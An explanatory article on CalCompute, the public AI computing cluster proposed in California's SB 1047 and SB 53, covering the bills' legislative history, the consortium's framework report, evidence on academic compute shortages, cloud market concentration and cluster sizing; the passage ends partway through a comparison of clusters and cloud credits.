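# CalCompute: the public computing cluster in California's frontier AI bills

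## Computing power, public clusters and California's two bills

CalCompute is a public computing cluster planned under California law, a large group of connected computers on which university researchers, startups and others could work on artificial intelligence (AI). It has not been built. Under a section of the state's Government Code enacted in 2025, a 14-member consortium would design the cluster and send the Legislature a plan, called the framework report, by January 1, 2027. The section does not take effect until the Legislature sets aside money for it.

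Senate Bill (SB) 1047 proposed CalCompute in 2024, along with safety rules for developers of the largest AI models, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill. The next year, SB 53 revived the proposal with lighter rules, and Newsom signed that bill.

A private group, the UC CalCompute Coalition, also uses the name CalCompute. Its *What Is CalCompute?* describes the coalition as a group of University of California (UC) students, alumni and faculty that works with several advocacy organisations and is independent of the state. In a fundraising appeal that points to the coalition's website, the group calls itself just CalCompute and presents the report it is writing as the one SB 53 requires. Under the statute, that report must come from the consortium through the Government Operations Agency (GovOps), the state agency that would house it.

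### Compute, GPUs, clusters and the cloud

Training an AI model means adjusting a very large set of numbers, called weights, until the model's outputs fit the data. For a leading model, this takes an enormous amount of arithmetic. In AI, "compute" means the processing power needed to train a model and to run or study it afterwards. People measure it in operations (single additions or multiplications) or chip-hours (one chip working for one hour).

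Most of the arithmetic happens on graphics processing units, or GPUs. Engineers designed these chips to draw images, which requires doing the same simple calculation for many pixels at once, and training a model is a similar job. One GPU is far too slow to train a large model, so developers join thousands of them into a cluster. The network between the chips matters about as much as the chips themselves, because the chips work on pieces of a single calculation and have to exchange results constantly. The same GPUs scattered over a hundred offices would spend most of their time waiting for results.

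SB 1047, reproduced in AGORA's archive of AI laws as *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), defines a computing cluster as a set of machines connected at over 100 gigabits per second, with a theoretical capacity of at least 10^20 operations per second. Both bills set their threshold for the largest models at 10^26 training operations. A cluster that only just met the definition would need a million seconds, or about eleven and a half days, to perform that many operations at top speed. Real training runs fall well short of top speed, and at 40 percent of it the job would take 29 days.

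The UC CalCompute Coalition's *Where Things Stand* puts the shared computing power in the federal government's pilot programme for AI researchers at about 3.77 × 10^18 operations per second, equivalent to roughly 5,000 Nvidia H100 GPUs. Running at full speed with no other users, those machines would take about ten months to perform the same 10^26 operations. Plenty of AI research needs far less. Adjusting a small trained model, or testing how it behaves, may take only a few GPUs, so the 10^26 threshold is a poor guide to what researchers doing that work lack.

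Marketplace's *California explores possibility of public GPU infrastructure* (2025) reports that companies such as Meta, Microsoft and xAI have spent billions of dollars on GPUs and own hundreds of thousands of them or more. It adds that only a handful of companies can now afford to build and study the most advanced models.

Everyone else mostly rents computing power from cloud services. A cloud service is a business that owns, houses, powers and repairs computers and lets customers use them over the internet for a fee, often by the hour. Amazon, Google and Microsoft together hold two-thirds of the world market, according to the UC CalCompute Coalition, which cites no source for the figure. The term "public cloud" can be misleading, because "cloud" describes how people reach the machines and leaves open who owns them. In the computer industry, it usually means a commercial cloud that sells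 to any customer, such as Amazon's. The "public cloud computing cluster" in the California bills is closer to a public library.

### What public compute is, and what it gets mistaken for

Public compute is computing power that a public body owns or pays for and allocates under public rules. CalCompute would be publicly owned. People often confuse publicly owned compute with compute credits, which are grants of time on a commercial cloud.

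If a state gives a university lab $50,000 in cloud credits and the cloud company charges $2 an hour per GPU (both figures are illustrative), the lab gets 25,000 GPU-hours, enough to run 100 GPUs for a little over ten days. Once the credits are used, the state owns nothing. Had it put the money towards a cluster, it would still have hardware the next year, along with electricity bills, staff to pay and chips that go out of date. Credits can start quickly, and the state can cut them as easily as expand them, but the company controls the machines, sets the price and terms of use, and chooses the chips. The two schemes might look the same to a researcher applying, because a state can hand out credits under public rules.

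CalCompute is also separate from the computing systems California uses for its own work. The Department of Technology, which is part of GovOps, hosts a mainframe on which the State Controller's Office runs payroll, personnel and accounting systems, as California Assembly Budget Subcommittee No. 5's *Agenda* (2026) describes. The same agenda covers a March 2026 executive order directing several state bodies, including GovOps, to give state employees access to approved generative AI tools. These projects share an agency with CalCompute but little else, since their users are civil servants doing the state's work.

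In November 2026, KQED's *Why California's Universities Are Setting Up Their Own AI Data Centers* reported that the California Community Colleges want $21 million from the state to develop a more independent AI network, and that UC is considering a similar step but has made no formal proposal. The aim is an in-house alternative to products such as ChatGPT. A UC data center of this kind could look very much like CalCompute from the outside, and SB 53 would put CalCompute at UC if possible. But a chatbot service for students would not by itself give startups or outside researchers any computing time.

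CalCompute can also be confused with rules about private compute, because SB 1047 contained both. The bill would have placed duties on anyone operating a computing cluster, as it defined the term. According to BillSponsor's *California Senate Bill 1047*, a page on a bill-tracking site, an operator would have needed written procedures for customers who bought enough compute to train one of the largest models, including a check on whether a prospective customer meant to do so. Such rules regulate the owners of existing machines but don't add new ones, and a state could adopt either policy without the other.

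### The two bills

State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 on February 7, 2024. For models that took more than 10^26 operations and $100 million to train, it would have required developers to write and follow a safety protocol, keep the ability to shut the model down, hire an outside auditor every year, and withhold any model that posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or comparable harm. The bill's opening findings also made the state responsible for keeping compute accessible to academic researchers and startups as well as large companies, and the bill proposed CalCompute for this purpose. The Senate passed an early version 32 to 1 in May. After heavy amendment, the Assembly passed the bill 48 to 16 on August 28, and the Senate accepted the changes 30 to 9 the next day. Newsom vetoed it on September 29. According to the UC CalCompute Coalition's summary, his stated reason was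 that the rules covered models based on size alone, regardless of whether anyone was using them in high-risk settings.

Wiener introduced SB 53 in 2025, and Newsom signed it on September 29, exactly a year after the veto. It became Chapter 138 of that year's statutes. The law, the California Legislature's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025), requires developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations to report serious safety incidents to the state and not to retaliate against whistleblowers. Those with revenues over $500 million must also publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The law drops the earlier bill's outside audits and shutdown requirement. It keeps CalCompute, but in a separate section and a different legal code from the developers' duties. Developers must meet those duties even if the state never funds or plans the cluster.

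### How a California law gets its money

In each house, a bill that would cost the state money normally goes through policy committees, which judge whether the proposal is a good one, and then the appropriations committee, which looks at its cost, before the full vote. SB 1047 passed the Senate's judiciary and governmental organization committees in April 2024 with no votes against it and reached Senate Appropriations in May. That committee placed it on the suspense file, a holding list for bills whose estimated cost passes a set threshold. The committee goes through the whole list in one hearing, where it releases some bills, amends others and blocks the rest. It released SB 1047 with amendments after ten days, by 5 votes to 0. The Assembly's appropriations committee also released the bill from its suspense file with amendments in August, by 11 votes to 3.

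An appropriations committee reviews a bill's expected cost and decides whether to let it go on to the floor. Despite the committee's name, its approval normally doesn't appropriate any money. The heading of SB 53, for example, reads "Fiscal Committee: YES" and "Appropriation: NO".

An appropriation is a legislative act that authorises spending for a stated purpose, and most appropriations are made in the yearly Budget Act. The governor proposes a budget in January and revises it in May. Budget subcommittees in each house review the requests agency by agency, and the Legislature must pass a budget bill by June 15, before the fiscal year begins on July 1. A proposed figure can go through this process unchanged. Brumer and Muchnik (2026), in *Gov. Gavin Newsom preserves $350 million UC funding increase in May budget*, reported that Newsom's revision kept the UC increase at the amount he had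 proposed in January. The final agreement can also come late. The governor and the two houses did not announce their agreement on the 2026–27 budget until June 26, according to *2026 Budget Act Agreement* (Knaus and Rodriguez, 2026).

SB 53 requires the Department of Technology to review the law's definitions every year, starting with a report due by January 1, 2027. The bill provided no staff for this work, so the governor's 2026–27 budget included a request for one permanent manager and $360,000 for temporary help or consultants, according to the California Senate Committee on Budget and Fiscal Review's *Subcommittee No. 4 Agenda* (2026) for April 23. The department warned that it would miss the deadline without the money, and the subcommittee's staff recommended approval.

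The Legislature can also set aside money for a program before the law creating it takes effect. The 2025–26 budget included $1.5 million a year for a new education council within GovOps, on condition that the bills creating the council became law. The Legislature could have done the same for CalCompute but did not.

Legislators have ordinary reasons to pass a law without funding it. They may agree on an aim in a year when they cannot agree on how much to spend, and a bill that commits the state to no spending gets through the appropriations committee more easily. The drawback is that the programme must then compete for money in a separate process, against everything else the state could fund.

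The item lists in both subcommittees' April 2026 agendas include the Department of Technology's SB 53 request but nothing under CalCompute's name. CalCompute is also not among the five GovOps items listed in the Senate subcommittee's *Agenda* (2026) for May 28. The agendas do not determine the final budget, and lawmakers continue to amend the Budget Act after passing it. The June 26 version of one amending bill, AB 111, published as the California Legislature's *Budget Act of 2026* (2026), would add a GovOps spending item that the bill's title identifies only by number.

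### Timeline

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| February 7, 2024 | Wiener introduces SB 1047, which proposes CalCompute |
| May 21, 2024 | The Senate passes SB 1047, 32–1 |
| August 28–29, 2024 | The Assembly passes the amended bill, 48–16, and the Senate agrees, 30–9 |
| September 29, 2024 | Newsom vetoes SB 1047 |
| September 29, 2025 | Newsom signs SB 53, which adds the CalCompute section to the Government Code |
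| April 2026 | Budget subcommittees take up SB 53 staffing for the Department of Technology, with no item named CalCompute |
| June 26, 2026 | The governor and both houses announce agreement on the 2026–27 budget |
| January 1, 2027 | Statutory deadline for the framework report |

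## What the bills said: from building a cluster to planning one

Until August 2024, SB 1047 would have had a state department hire consultants to build a computing cluster called CalCompute. Under the version that reached Governor Newsom, and later under SB 53, a panel would instead write a plan for CalCompute.

### The original plan

The July 3, 2024 version of the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) was the last to contain the original plan in full, under which the Department of Technology would commission consultants "to create a public cloud computing cluster". CalMatters' *SB 1047* (2024), a page in the news organisation's database of California bills, reprints the official summaries of successive versions. The same instruction appears in them from at least April 30.

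The cluster's "primary focus" would have been both researching the safe and secure deployment of large AI models and "fostering equitable innovation". It would have included "a fully owned and hosted cloud platform", staff to run it, and staff to train and support its users. Every later version kept these three components almost unchanged. The consultants would have come from national laboratories and universities, and from any relevant professional associations or private companies.

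Even this version was partly a planning exercise. The consultants had to work seven considerations into a plan:

- existing cloud providers, their relative computing power and their prices
- possible partnerships
- rules for choosing projects
- the downstream effects of what users did with the machines
- the computing resources, data and expertise California could call on in an emergency
- the state's investment in training technology workers
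- CalCompute's likely effect on keeping such workers in public jobs

The original section did not guarantee a cluster either. Like the later versions, it depended on an appropriation, and it set no size for the cluster or date for finishing it. But once funded, the department would have had a continuing duty to work toward getting one built, which nobody has under the later texts, and it would have reported to the Legislature on progress every year.

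### When the wording changed, and who asked

The first sign of a change came in *SB 1047* (2024), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's staff analysis of the bill for its June 18 hearing. The analysis listed six matters on which Senator Wiener had agreed to keep working with the committee, including placing CalCompute in California's university system instead of the Department of Technology.

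That commitment was about location and did not mention replacing construction with planning. In his statement in the same analysis, Wiener still described "a public AI research cluster" that would let startups, researchers and community groups take part in developing large AI systems. The promise did not take effect straight away, as two more versions of the bill, released on June 20 and July 3, left the project with the Department of Technology.

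The switch came in August. BillSponsor's list of actions shows that the Assembly Appropriations Committee passed the bill "as amended" on August 15 and that the new text appeared on August 19. In the August 19 version, as CalMatters reproduces it, the old section on consultants is marked as deleted, and the new section on a consortium directly follows it. Lawmakers therefore replaced the consultants with a consortium some time between July 3 and August 19, and the change formally entered the bill with the amendments that the appropriations committee had required for its approval. Further amendments on August 22 did not change the CalCompute section.

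It is harder to establish who asked for the change. Wiener's promise to the privacy committee explains why the new text gives preference to the University of California, but not why the bill moved from building a cluster to planning one, since a university could have done either.

Cost is a plausible reason, given which committee the amendments came from. The Department of Technology had estimated that the original plan would need about $7.5 million for staff, consultants and training in its first year. The same amendments also removed the Frontier Model Division, a new state office that would have overseen developers, so a general effort to cut the bill's new state programs and offices would explain both changes. But this is an inference from timing. The Senate's floor analysis of October 2024, which CalMatters also reproduces, does not identify anyone who requested the change. It still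 lists the Department of Technology's estimate as a cost of the bill, although the amendments had dropped that plan two months earlier.

Unions may also be a source, at least for the labour provisions added in the same amendment. The state council of the Service Employees International Union was registered as a supporter of the bill in June, but the floor analysis does not credit a union with the new wording.

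### From the vetoed bill to SB 53

The enrolled version of the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), which went to the governor, contains the consortium in nearly its present form. Newsom's veto message did not mention CalCompute, and Wiener copied the section into his next bill almost word for word.

AGORA's *California SB 53 March 2025 (CalCompute and Whistleblowers)* (2025) preserves an early text of SB 53, which had only two parts, CalCompute followed by protections for whistleblowers. The CalCompute part differed from the vetoed section in two details. The report was due a year later, and an appropriation in any measure, not just a budget act, could bring the section into force. Between March and September 2025, lawmakers specified which official fills each of the 14 seats and added a clause dissolving the consortium.

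| | SB 1047, July 3, 2024 | SB 1047 as passed, August 2024 | SB 53, March 2025 | SB 53 as signed, September 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who does the work | Consultants hired by the Department of Technology | A 14-member consortium in GovOps | Same | Same, with fixed seats |
| The task | Create the cluster | Develop a framework for creating it | Same | Same |
| Stated aims | Research into safe deployment of large models; equitable innovation | Research and innovation that benefit the public; wider access to computing | Same | Same |
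| Location | Not specified | University of California, "to the extent possible" | Same | Same |
| Reports to the Legislature | Every year | One, by January 1, 2026 | One, by January 1, 2027 | Same |
| When the body ends | No provision | No provision | No provision | On submitting the report |
| Outside money | The department may take donations, grants and local funds | The university may take donations if it hosts the cluster | Same | Same |
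| What brings the section into force | An appropriation in a budget act | Same | An appropriation in a budget act or other measure | Same |

### What dropped out and what came in

The safety purpose shrank the most. The later texts no longer name research into safe deployment as a focus. They call for a framework that advances AI that is "safe, ethical, equitable, and sustainable", so safety becomes one of four qualities the state hopes to encourage in AI, rather than a subject for research on the cluster. The framework must do this, "at a minimum", by fostering research and innovation that benefit the public and by expanding access to computing. That wording would allow a consortium to put safety research first, but one that gave it no special place would probably still comply.

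The new text drops the review of downstream harms and the survey of what California could call on in a security, health or natural disaster emergency. It does require a survey of cloud computing in the state, but that survey need not cover data, human expertise or emergencies. It also no longer explicitly requires the consultants' analysis of dominant cloud providers and their pricing.

The later bill also dropped the yearly progress reports, which fits the panel's new task, since a panel that exists to write one report has little progress to describe each year. The change of task doesn't explain the other omissions. A plan for a cluster could easily cover harmful uses or emergencies, and the original bill required its planners to cover them.

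SB 53 also dropped SB 1047's finding about access to compute for researchers and startups. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) has sixteen findings, on subjects such as transparency, whistleblowers and catastrophic risk, but none addresses such access. That aim appears only in the CalCompute section.

Public benefit is the newer of the two minimum aims. The original plan already included "equitable innovation", and the later texts add that it should be achieved by expanding access to computing. Neither aim comes with a measure. A cluster would expand access whether it served only university laboratories or only startups.

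The labour provisions are more concrete. The one that sounds strongest, a requirement that the consortium follow all relevant labour laws and standards, has the least effect because the consortium's members are unpaid and produce only a report. The three seats that SB 53 reserves for labour organisations are likely to matter more, as are two required parts of the report, on training and on the use of existing public employees. Under the original plan, by contrast, outside consultants would have done much of the work.

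The original bill listed private-sector stakeholders among the possible consultants and required a process for forming partnerships. SB 53 instead requires the consortium to describe in detail any proposed deal with a company or other nongovernmental body and to show that the deal fits the rules on ownership and location.

### The seven parts of the framework report

SB 53 requires seven elements in the framework report, lettered A to G. They take up less than a page, and most leave the difficult decision to the consortium.

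Element A is a survey of the cloud computing that public bodies, companies and nonprofits in California already run. The consortium would have to decide what counts as a cloud platform. A university supercomputer that researchers queue to use might not qualify, but leaving such machines out would make the shortage look worse than it is. The consortium would also need to work out whether the shortage is of machines, money to rent them, or people who know how to use them. None of the seven elements requires an estimate of how much computing time researchers and startups would use, though choosing a sensible size for a cluster is hard without one.

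The cluster's size matters most for element B, which covers the cost to the state of building and maintaining CalCompute and recommendations on possible funding sources. The original plan had no equivalent. Its consultants would have studied the costs and prices of existing platforms, but the bill did not require them to estimate the total cost to the state.

SB 53 sets no size for the cluster. SB 1047 defined a computing cluster, but the definition applied only within the chapter regulating developers and cluster operators, not to CalCompute. SB 53 doesn't define the term, so a single cabinet of GPUs and a hall with ten thousand of them could both qualify as a "public cloud computing cluster". The consortium would have to pick a size, or estimate the cost of several sizes and leave the choice to the Legislature.

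Element C covers governance and day-to-day operation. The consortium could not run the cluster, because it dissolves when it submits the report. It would therefore have to recommend another body to run it, and specify who appoints that body, who employs the staff, and who answers to the Legislature if the machines sit idle or the money runs out.

Under element D, the consortium recommends rules for using CalCompute, including a process for deciding which users and projects get time on it. Much of what "equitable" means in practice would depend on these rules. They would need to cover whether a startup can use the cluster to build a product it will sell, whether it pays to do so, and whether researchers from outside California can apply. They would also need a principle for choosing between, for example, an applicant who wants four GPUs for a month and one who wants the whole machine for a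 week. Element D is also the obvious place to restore a check on harmful projects, since the statute no longer requires one separately.

Element E is an analysis of "the state's technology workforce", with recommendations for equitable ways into it and an account of CalCompute's role. The phrase could mean state government technology staff or everyone in California who works in technology. The broader reading seems more likely, because element G separately mentions the "current public sector workforce". A training scheme for state employees might reach a few hundred people, while a programme for the whole industry would involve colleges and employers across California. The original bill named degree programmes at the University of California, the California State University and the community colleges, but SB 53 does not name them here.

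Element F is the detailed description of private partnerships, contracts and licences. The consortium would have to show that each proposed deal complies with two earlier parts of the section, the preference for the University of California and the requirement of a fully owned and hosted platform with its own expert staff. Buying chips from a manufacturer would pass easily. Renting a commercial company's machines would be much harder to reconcile with "fully owned", and compute credits harder still. If the state owned the machines and a company housed or managed them, compliance would be debatable, and the consortium would have to argue for it. Element F does not require the consortium to show that a deal would serve the cluster's aims, such as widening access or benefiting the public.

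Element G covers how creating and running CalCompute can give priority to existing public employees. The consortium would need to sort the work into jobs that current staff could do, jobs they could do after training, and jobs that need outside hires. Giving current staff priority may be difficult. In the October 2024 floor analysis that CalMatters reproduces, the Department of Technology reported that private employers often pay people skilled in generative AI two or three times as much as the public sector does. The department had budgeted for outside consultants under the original plan partly for that reason.

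The elements depend on one another. The consortium cannot estimate the cost in B without some idea of the users in D, and the deals in F would change that cost. The list does not require a construction timetable, a particular site or a choice of chips. The consortium's job is to say how the state should build the cluster, not whether it should. Its recommendations would not bind the Legislature.

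### What SB 53 created in law

Much of the confusion about SB 53 comes from running together the cluster, the consortium and the framework.

The cluster would consist of the machines and the people who run them, but SB 53 does not require anyone to build it. The subdivision that begins "CalCompute shall include" is in practice a specification for the plan. It is worded like a command, but the section gives nobody the job of supplying the items listed. Even after an excellent framework report, the state would have no cluster until somebody decided to build one and found the money.

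A consortium of 14 people would write the plan. Newsom's signing of the bill did not create it, because the entire section takes effect only if money is appropriated. This includes the opening sentence, whose words "There is hereby established" can mislead even a careful reader into thinking the consortium already exists. The UC CalCompute Coalition, which supports the project, also interprets the law to mean that the consortium cannot form before an appropriation.

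The framework would be a document due January 1, 2027, but that deadline is also in the suspended section, so it binds nobody until the section becomes operative. The statute has no provision for an appropriation made after the deadline.

The section SB 53 added to the Government Code had no legal effect on the day of signing. If the Legislature appropriated money for it, the section would create a temporary panel to write one report.

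Common descriptions of SB 53 contain different errors. Saying that it "creates" CalCompute, for example, is false if CalCompute means the cluster. A September bill analysis (California Legislature, 2025) comes close to this mistake when it describes the bill as establishing a consortium "to create a public computing cluster" that would support AI research and safety testing. The consortium would only plan the cluster, and the CalCompute section does not mention safety testing. Both phrases fit the plan that lawmakers deleted in August 2024 better than they fit SB 53. The privacy committee's June 2024 analysis also stated that SB 1047 "creates CalCompute", but that was a fairer summary because the bill then assigned consultants to create a cluster if funding became available.

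"Establishes" is accurate for the consortium, provided the need for an appropriation is also mentioned. AGORA's summary of the March 2025 text described a consortium "to create" CalCompute. Its summary of the final law, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), corrects this to a consortium that will develop a framework for creating the cluster, but it omits the need for an appropriation, so a reader could reasonably assume that the consortium was already meeting.

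"Launches" is the least defensible of the three verbs because it implies that something has started. Signing the bill started nothing under this section, and an appropriation would first set up a committee. Another of the California Legislature's analyses of SB 53 avoids all these problems by opening its description of CalCompute with "Upon appropriation".

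## Broadening access for researchers and startups

Supporters of CalCompute argue that academics and small firms lack compute, and that this shortage pushes research toward commercial aims. They say the market will not correct this, because a few large companies control the supply, but that a state cluster would. Someone could agree about the shortage, its effects, and the market, and still want the state to hand out compute credits instead of building a cluster.

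### What lawmakers read in April 2025

The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), a staff analysis for the April 8 hearing, relied on a single Washington Post article, then 13 months old, for its evidence on this subject. According to the article, Meta aimed to acquire 350,000 GPUs, while Stanford's Natural Language Processing Group had 68. Companies produced 32 significant machine learning models in 2022 and academics produced three, whereas in 2014 most breakthroughs came from universities. Nearly 70 percent of people with AI doctorates were going into industry, up from 21 percent two decades earlier. The committee had received no letters opposing the bill, so its staff had no competing account to consider.

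Meta's GPU figure is more than 5,000 times Stanford's, but it was a purchasing target for a whole company, which needs chips to serve its products as well as to do research. Stanford's figure was the stock of one research group. It would be better to compare how many GPUs one researcher can use at each place. The doctorate figures point to a shortage of people. If high salaries draw researchers out of universities, a public cluster might persuade a few to stay, but it would not match the pay.

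Industry's share of notable models has since grown even larger. The *AI Index Report 2026*, from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, lists 87 notable models from industry in 2025, one from academia and five from collaborations between the two. The research group Epoch AI compiles the underlying list by hand, choosing models that advanced the state of the art, mattered historically or drew many citations. The list is therefore a reasonable guide to who builds the most prominent systems, but not to whether a university lab has enough compute for its own work.

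### How much compute academics have

Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues (2024) surveyed 50 academic researchers at 35 institutions in April 2024 for *$100K or 100 Days*. A typical respondent could use four GPUs for days at a time. About 85 percent had no budget for cloud computing, and 66 percent rated their institution's cluster at three out of five or lower. Waits for a GPU could reach two or three days. Forty-one percent said their institution's cluster could not spread a job over several machines, so they could not use it to train models that need more GPUs than one machine holds.

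The sample was small, and the survey spread by word of mouth, Twitter and academic Slack channels, so people with complaints may have been more likely to answer. Allen and Taufer's *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (November 2026) still gives the survey's figures of four GPUs and 85 percent.

Published papers offer a much larger sample. *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (Hao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) covers 5,889 conference papers from 2022 to 2024 on foundation models, the large models that others adapt to many tasks. Among those that reported a GPU count, the median was four. *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact* (Chen, Bao and colleagues, 2026) covers 13,921 papers on language processing. The median capacity reported in 2025 was 1,248 trillion operations per second, equal to that of four Nvidia A100 chips, a model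 launched in 2020. Only 11.7 percent of the 2025 papers that gave a GPU count used nine or more.

The median of four GPUs could mean that four are enough or that people could get no more, since experiments that nobody could afford to run don't result in papers. Papers also underreport GPU use. Hao and colleagues compared 140 papers with their first authors' own accounts and found that 46 percent had used more GPUs than the paper reported. The small survey is more useful than the large samples for judging whether researchers have enough GPUs, since most of its respondents wanted to run more computationally demanding experiments than their hardware allowed.

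The strongest contrary evidence is an older survey of more than 400 AI researchers by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. More respondents named talent than compute as the limit on their choice of projects. Academics and industry researchers reported similar use of hardware, although academics more often said their needs were growing faster than their access. The heaviest users were the most concerned. Gelles, Kinoshita and colleagues point out in *Resource Democratization*, their paper on the survey, that the debate over a compute gap had gone on without anyone studying the researchers it was supposed to harm.

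These findings are consistent if the shortage is severe for a minority of academics whose topics need many chips at once, and mild for many others. Hao and colleagues likewise found no strong overall difference between academic and industry papers, but a clear industry lead at the high end. More compute also doesn't reliably increase influence. In Chen and colleagues' data, a tenfold increase in GPU capacity was associated with a rise of only 3.5 percentage points in a paper's citation ranking.

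The evidence on startups is much weaker. In *If California actually wants to lead on AI*, published in CalMatters, Natalie Foster, president of the advocacy group Economic Security Project, writes of entrepreneurs "currently priced out of the market" but gives no figures for how many there are or what they cannot afford.

### Whether scarcity pushes research toward commerce

The Senate analysis based this step on the newspaper's report that researchers saw scholars tailoring their work for commercial use. It also quoted news that Meta was moving its research lab closer to its product team, which concerned the company's own staff.

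A shortage of GPUs could change academic research in two ways. A lab might partner with a company that has chips and end up working on what interests the company. Or it might stay independent and choose questions it can answer with a few GPUs, such as how well a company's finished model performs. Its research would then not need a commercial aim, though the company would still decide which models there are to study.

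There is fairly good evidence that academics have retreated from research topics that need a lot of compute. Ahmed and Wahed (2020), in *The De-democratization of AI*, analysed 171,394 papers from 57 computer science conferences. They found that large firms and the 50 top-ranked universities increased their presence after deep learning took off in 2012, and they attributed the widening gap between large firms and other universities to compute. *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (2024) found that teams made up only of academics had become rarer in compute-heavy topics, especially foundation models. Both works show who left a topic but not what those researchers did next, and the argument for CalCompute depends on what they did next.

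The evidence on partnerships is mixed. According to *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025), papers funded by the largest technology firms attract more citations but are also more insular. In *Open Science, Closed Models*, Trišović and Sivaloganathan (2026) studied 104,226 papers that cite AI models and found that the share of computer science papers with an industry author fell from 19.2 percent in 2018–2022 to 9.1 percent in 2023–2025. If scarcity were pushing academics to work with companies, that share would probably have risen. Trišović and Sivaloganathan suggest that companies now influence science more through the models and machines they supply and less through co-authors. That is plausible, but the data would look the same if the companies' influence had weakened.

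Public money also steers research. Allen and Taufer worry that faculty pursue what is fundable over what they think most important, and that universities concentrate hiring in areas favoured by big national programmes. Researchers would gain a second place to apply with CalCompute, where whoever allocated time would also have preferences, but different ones from a company's.

### Amazon, Google and Microsoft

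The claim that three companies dominate computing power comes mainly from the Economic Security Project, whose California affiliate co-sponsored SB 53. Foster made it in her commentary after the veto of SB 1047. The group repeated it in *Governor Newsom Signs SB 53* (2025), issued on the day of the signing, and added that CalCompute would "dilute this concentrated market". The UC CalCompute Coalition's two-thirds figure is part of the same argument.

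Two-thirds is a little high. Synergy Research Group's *Cloud Market Share Trends* (2025) put the combined share of Amazon, Microsoft and Google at 63 percent of spending on cloud infrastructure in the third quarter of 2025, up from 61 percent two years before. A year later, their shares were 26, 19 and 16 percent respectively, or 61 percent combined, according to the same firm's data reported in *Cloud Market Share Q3* (Haranas, 2026). These figures cover all cloud infrastructure, much of which has nothing to do with AI.

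Epoch AI estimates that five companies owned 71 percent of the world's AI chip computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. Its newsletter gives a lower figure of about two-thirds. The five include Meta and Oracle as well as the three companies usually named. Ownership is concentrated, and by this measure increasingly so, but "just three companies" is inaccurate.

Companies that own chips may also let others use them. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI and Anthropic get almost all their compute from cloud providers, and estimates that the best-funded AI developers together probably used less than half of the world's supply at the end of 2025. Concentration harms small customers if it raises prices or makes it hard to switch providers. Britain's competition regulator thinks something like this is happening, as DCD reported in *"Competition is not working well," says UK CMA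 concluding cloud market investigation*. Amazon and Microsoft had since cut their fees for switching providers, but not by enough to satisfy the regulator, according to *UK watchdog says AWS and Microsoft must do more* (Stanciuc, October 2026).

The largest cloud providers can evidently charge a high price for computing, but they haven't stopped smaller ones from charging far less. *AquiLLM* (2026), a paper on an AI system for research groups, lists September 2026 rental prices for an H100 of about $7 to $11 an hour from Amazon or Microsoft and $2 to $3.50 from specialist GPU clouds. At those rates, four H100s for a month would cost $20,000 to $32,000 from the large companies and $6,000 to $10,000 from the specialists.

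CalCompute would be too small to change any of this. Stanford HAI estimates the world's AI computing capacity at the equivalent of 17.1 million H100s, so a cluster of 1,000 H100s would add about 0.006 percent.

A better reason to think that the market will leave academics short is that researchers who publish their results for anyone to use cannot sell them to pay for GPUs. Even if the cloud market were not concentrated and every provider charged only what its machines cost to run, a researcher with no cloud budget could not rent them. This argument doesn't apply to startups, which can raise money from investors against future profits. It also doesn't favour a cluster over grants, since grants for cloud time would solve the same problem.

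### What 1,000 chips could do

SB 53 doesn't set a size for the cluster. Suppose, for example, that it had 1,000 chips, each with a top speed of 10^15 operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic, roughly that of Nvidia's H100. At 40 percent of top speed during training, the cluster would perform 1,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 4 × 10^17 operations per second. It would take 2.5 × 10^8 seconds, or about eight years, to reach the law's threshold of 10^26 operations. The H100's successor, the B200, has a top speed of about 2.25 × 10^15 operations per second in the same arithmetic.

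| Top speed of each chip | Time for 1,000 chips to reach 10^26 operations | Chips needed to do it in 100 days |
|---|---|---|
| 10^15 per second (about an H100) | 7.9 years | 29,000 |
| 2.25 × 10^15 per second (B200) | 3.5 years | 13,000 |

Some developers train in 8-bit arithmetic, which roughly doubles a B200's speed and would shorten the run to under two years. That one project would still occupy every chip throughout. A cluster of this size would not let academics or startups compete to build the largest models. This limit matters for Foster's argument, which starts from the massive computing power needed to build advanced AI, but much less for most academic work. In Khandelwal and colleagues' survey, 70 to 80 percent of respondents used GPUs for fine-tuning (further training of a finished model for a particular task), running models or training small ones.

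A cluster of 1,000 chips could support many researchers doing that work. Khandelwal and colleagues timed a few training steps on eight H100s to estimate how long it would take to train several models from scratch. A model with 1 billion parameters would take four days, and one with 6.9 billion would take 32 days. Split into groups of eight, the cluster could serve 125 labs at once, each training a 6.9-billion-parameter model in about a month. Split into groups of four, it could give 250 researchers as many GPUs as a typical survey respondent had, and these would be newer and faster.

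The whole machine could also train a language model with 32 billion parameters from scratch, which few universities can do. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token, or fragment of text, in the data. With 6 trillion tokens, that comes to about 1.2 × 10^24 operations, which would take the 1,000 H100s 33 days. OLMo 3.1 Think 32B, a model of that size from the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI, has nearly 90 times fewer parameters than xAI's Grok 4 but achieved comparable results on several benchmarks, according to Stanford HAI.

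Running open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, is even easier. At two bytes per weight, a 32-billion-parameter model takes up 64 gigabytes, so it fits on a single H100, which has 80 gigabytes of memory. A researcher who has the weights can examine the model's internal workings and alter them, which a company's paid interface normally does not allow.

### A cluster or credits

Compute credits could deliver much of this sooner than a public cluster, so the choice between them depends partly on price. Khandelwal and colleagues found that a machine with eight A100s cost less than $200,000 to buy and about $650,000 to reserve from Amazon for five years. But only the rental price includes electricity, cooling and the building.

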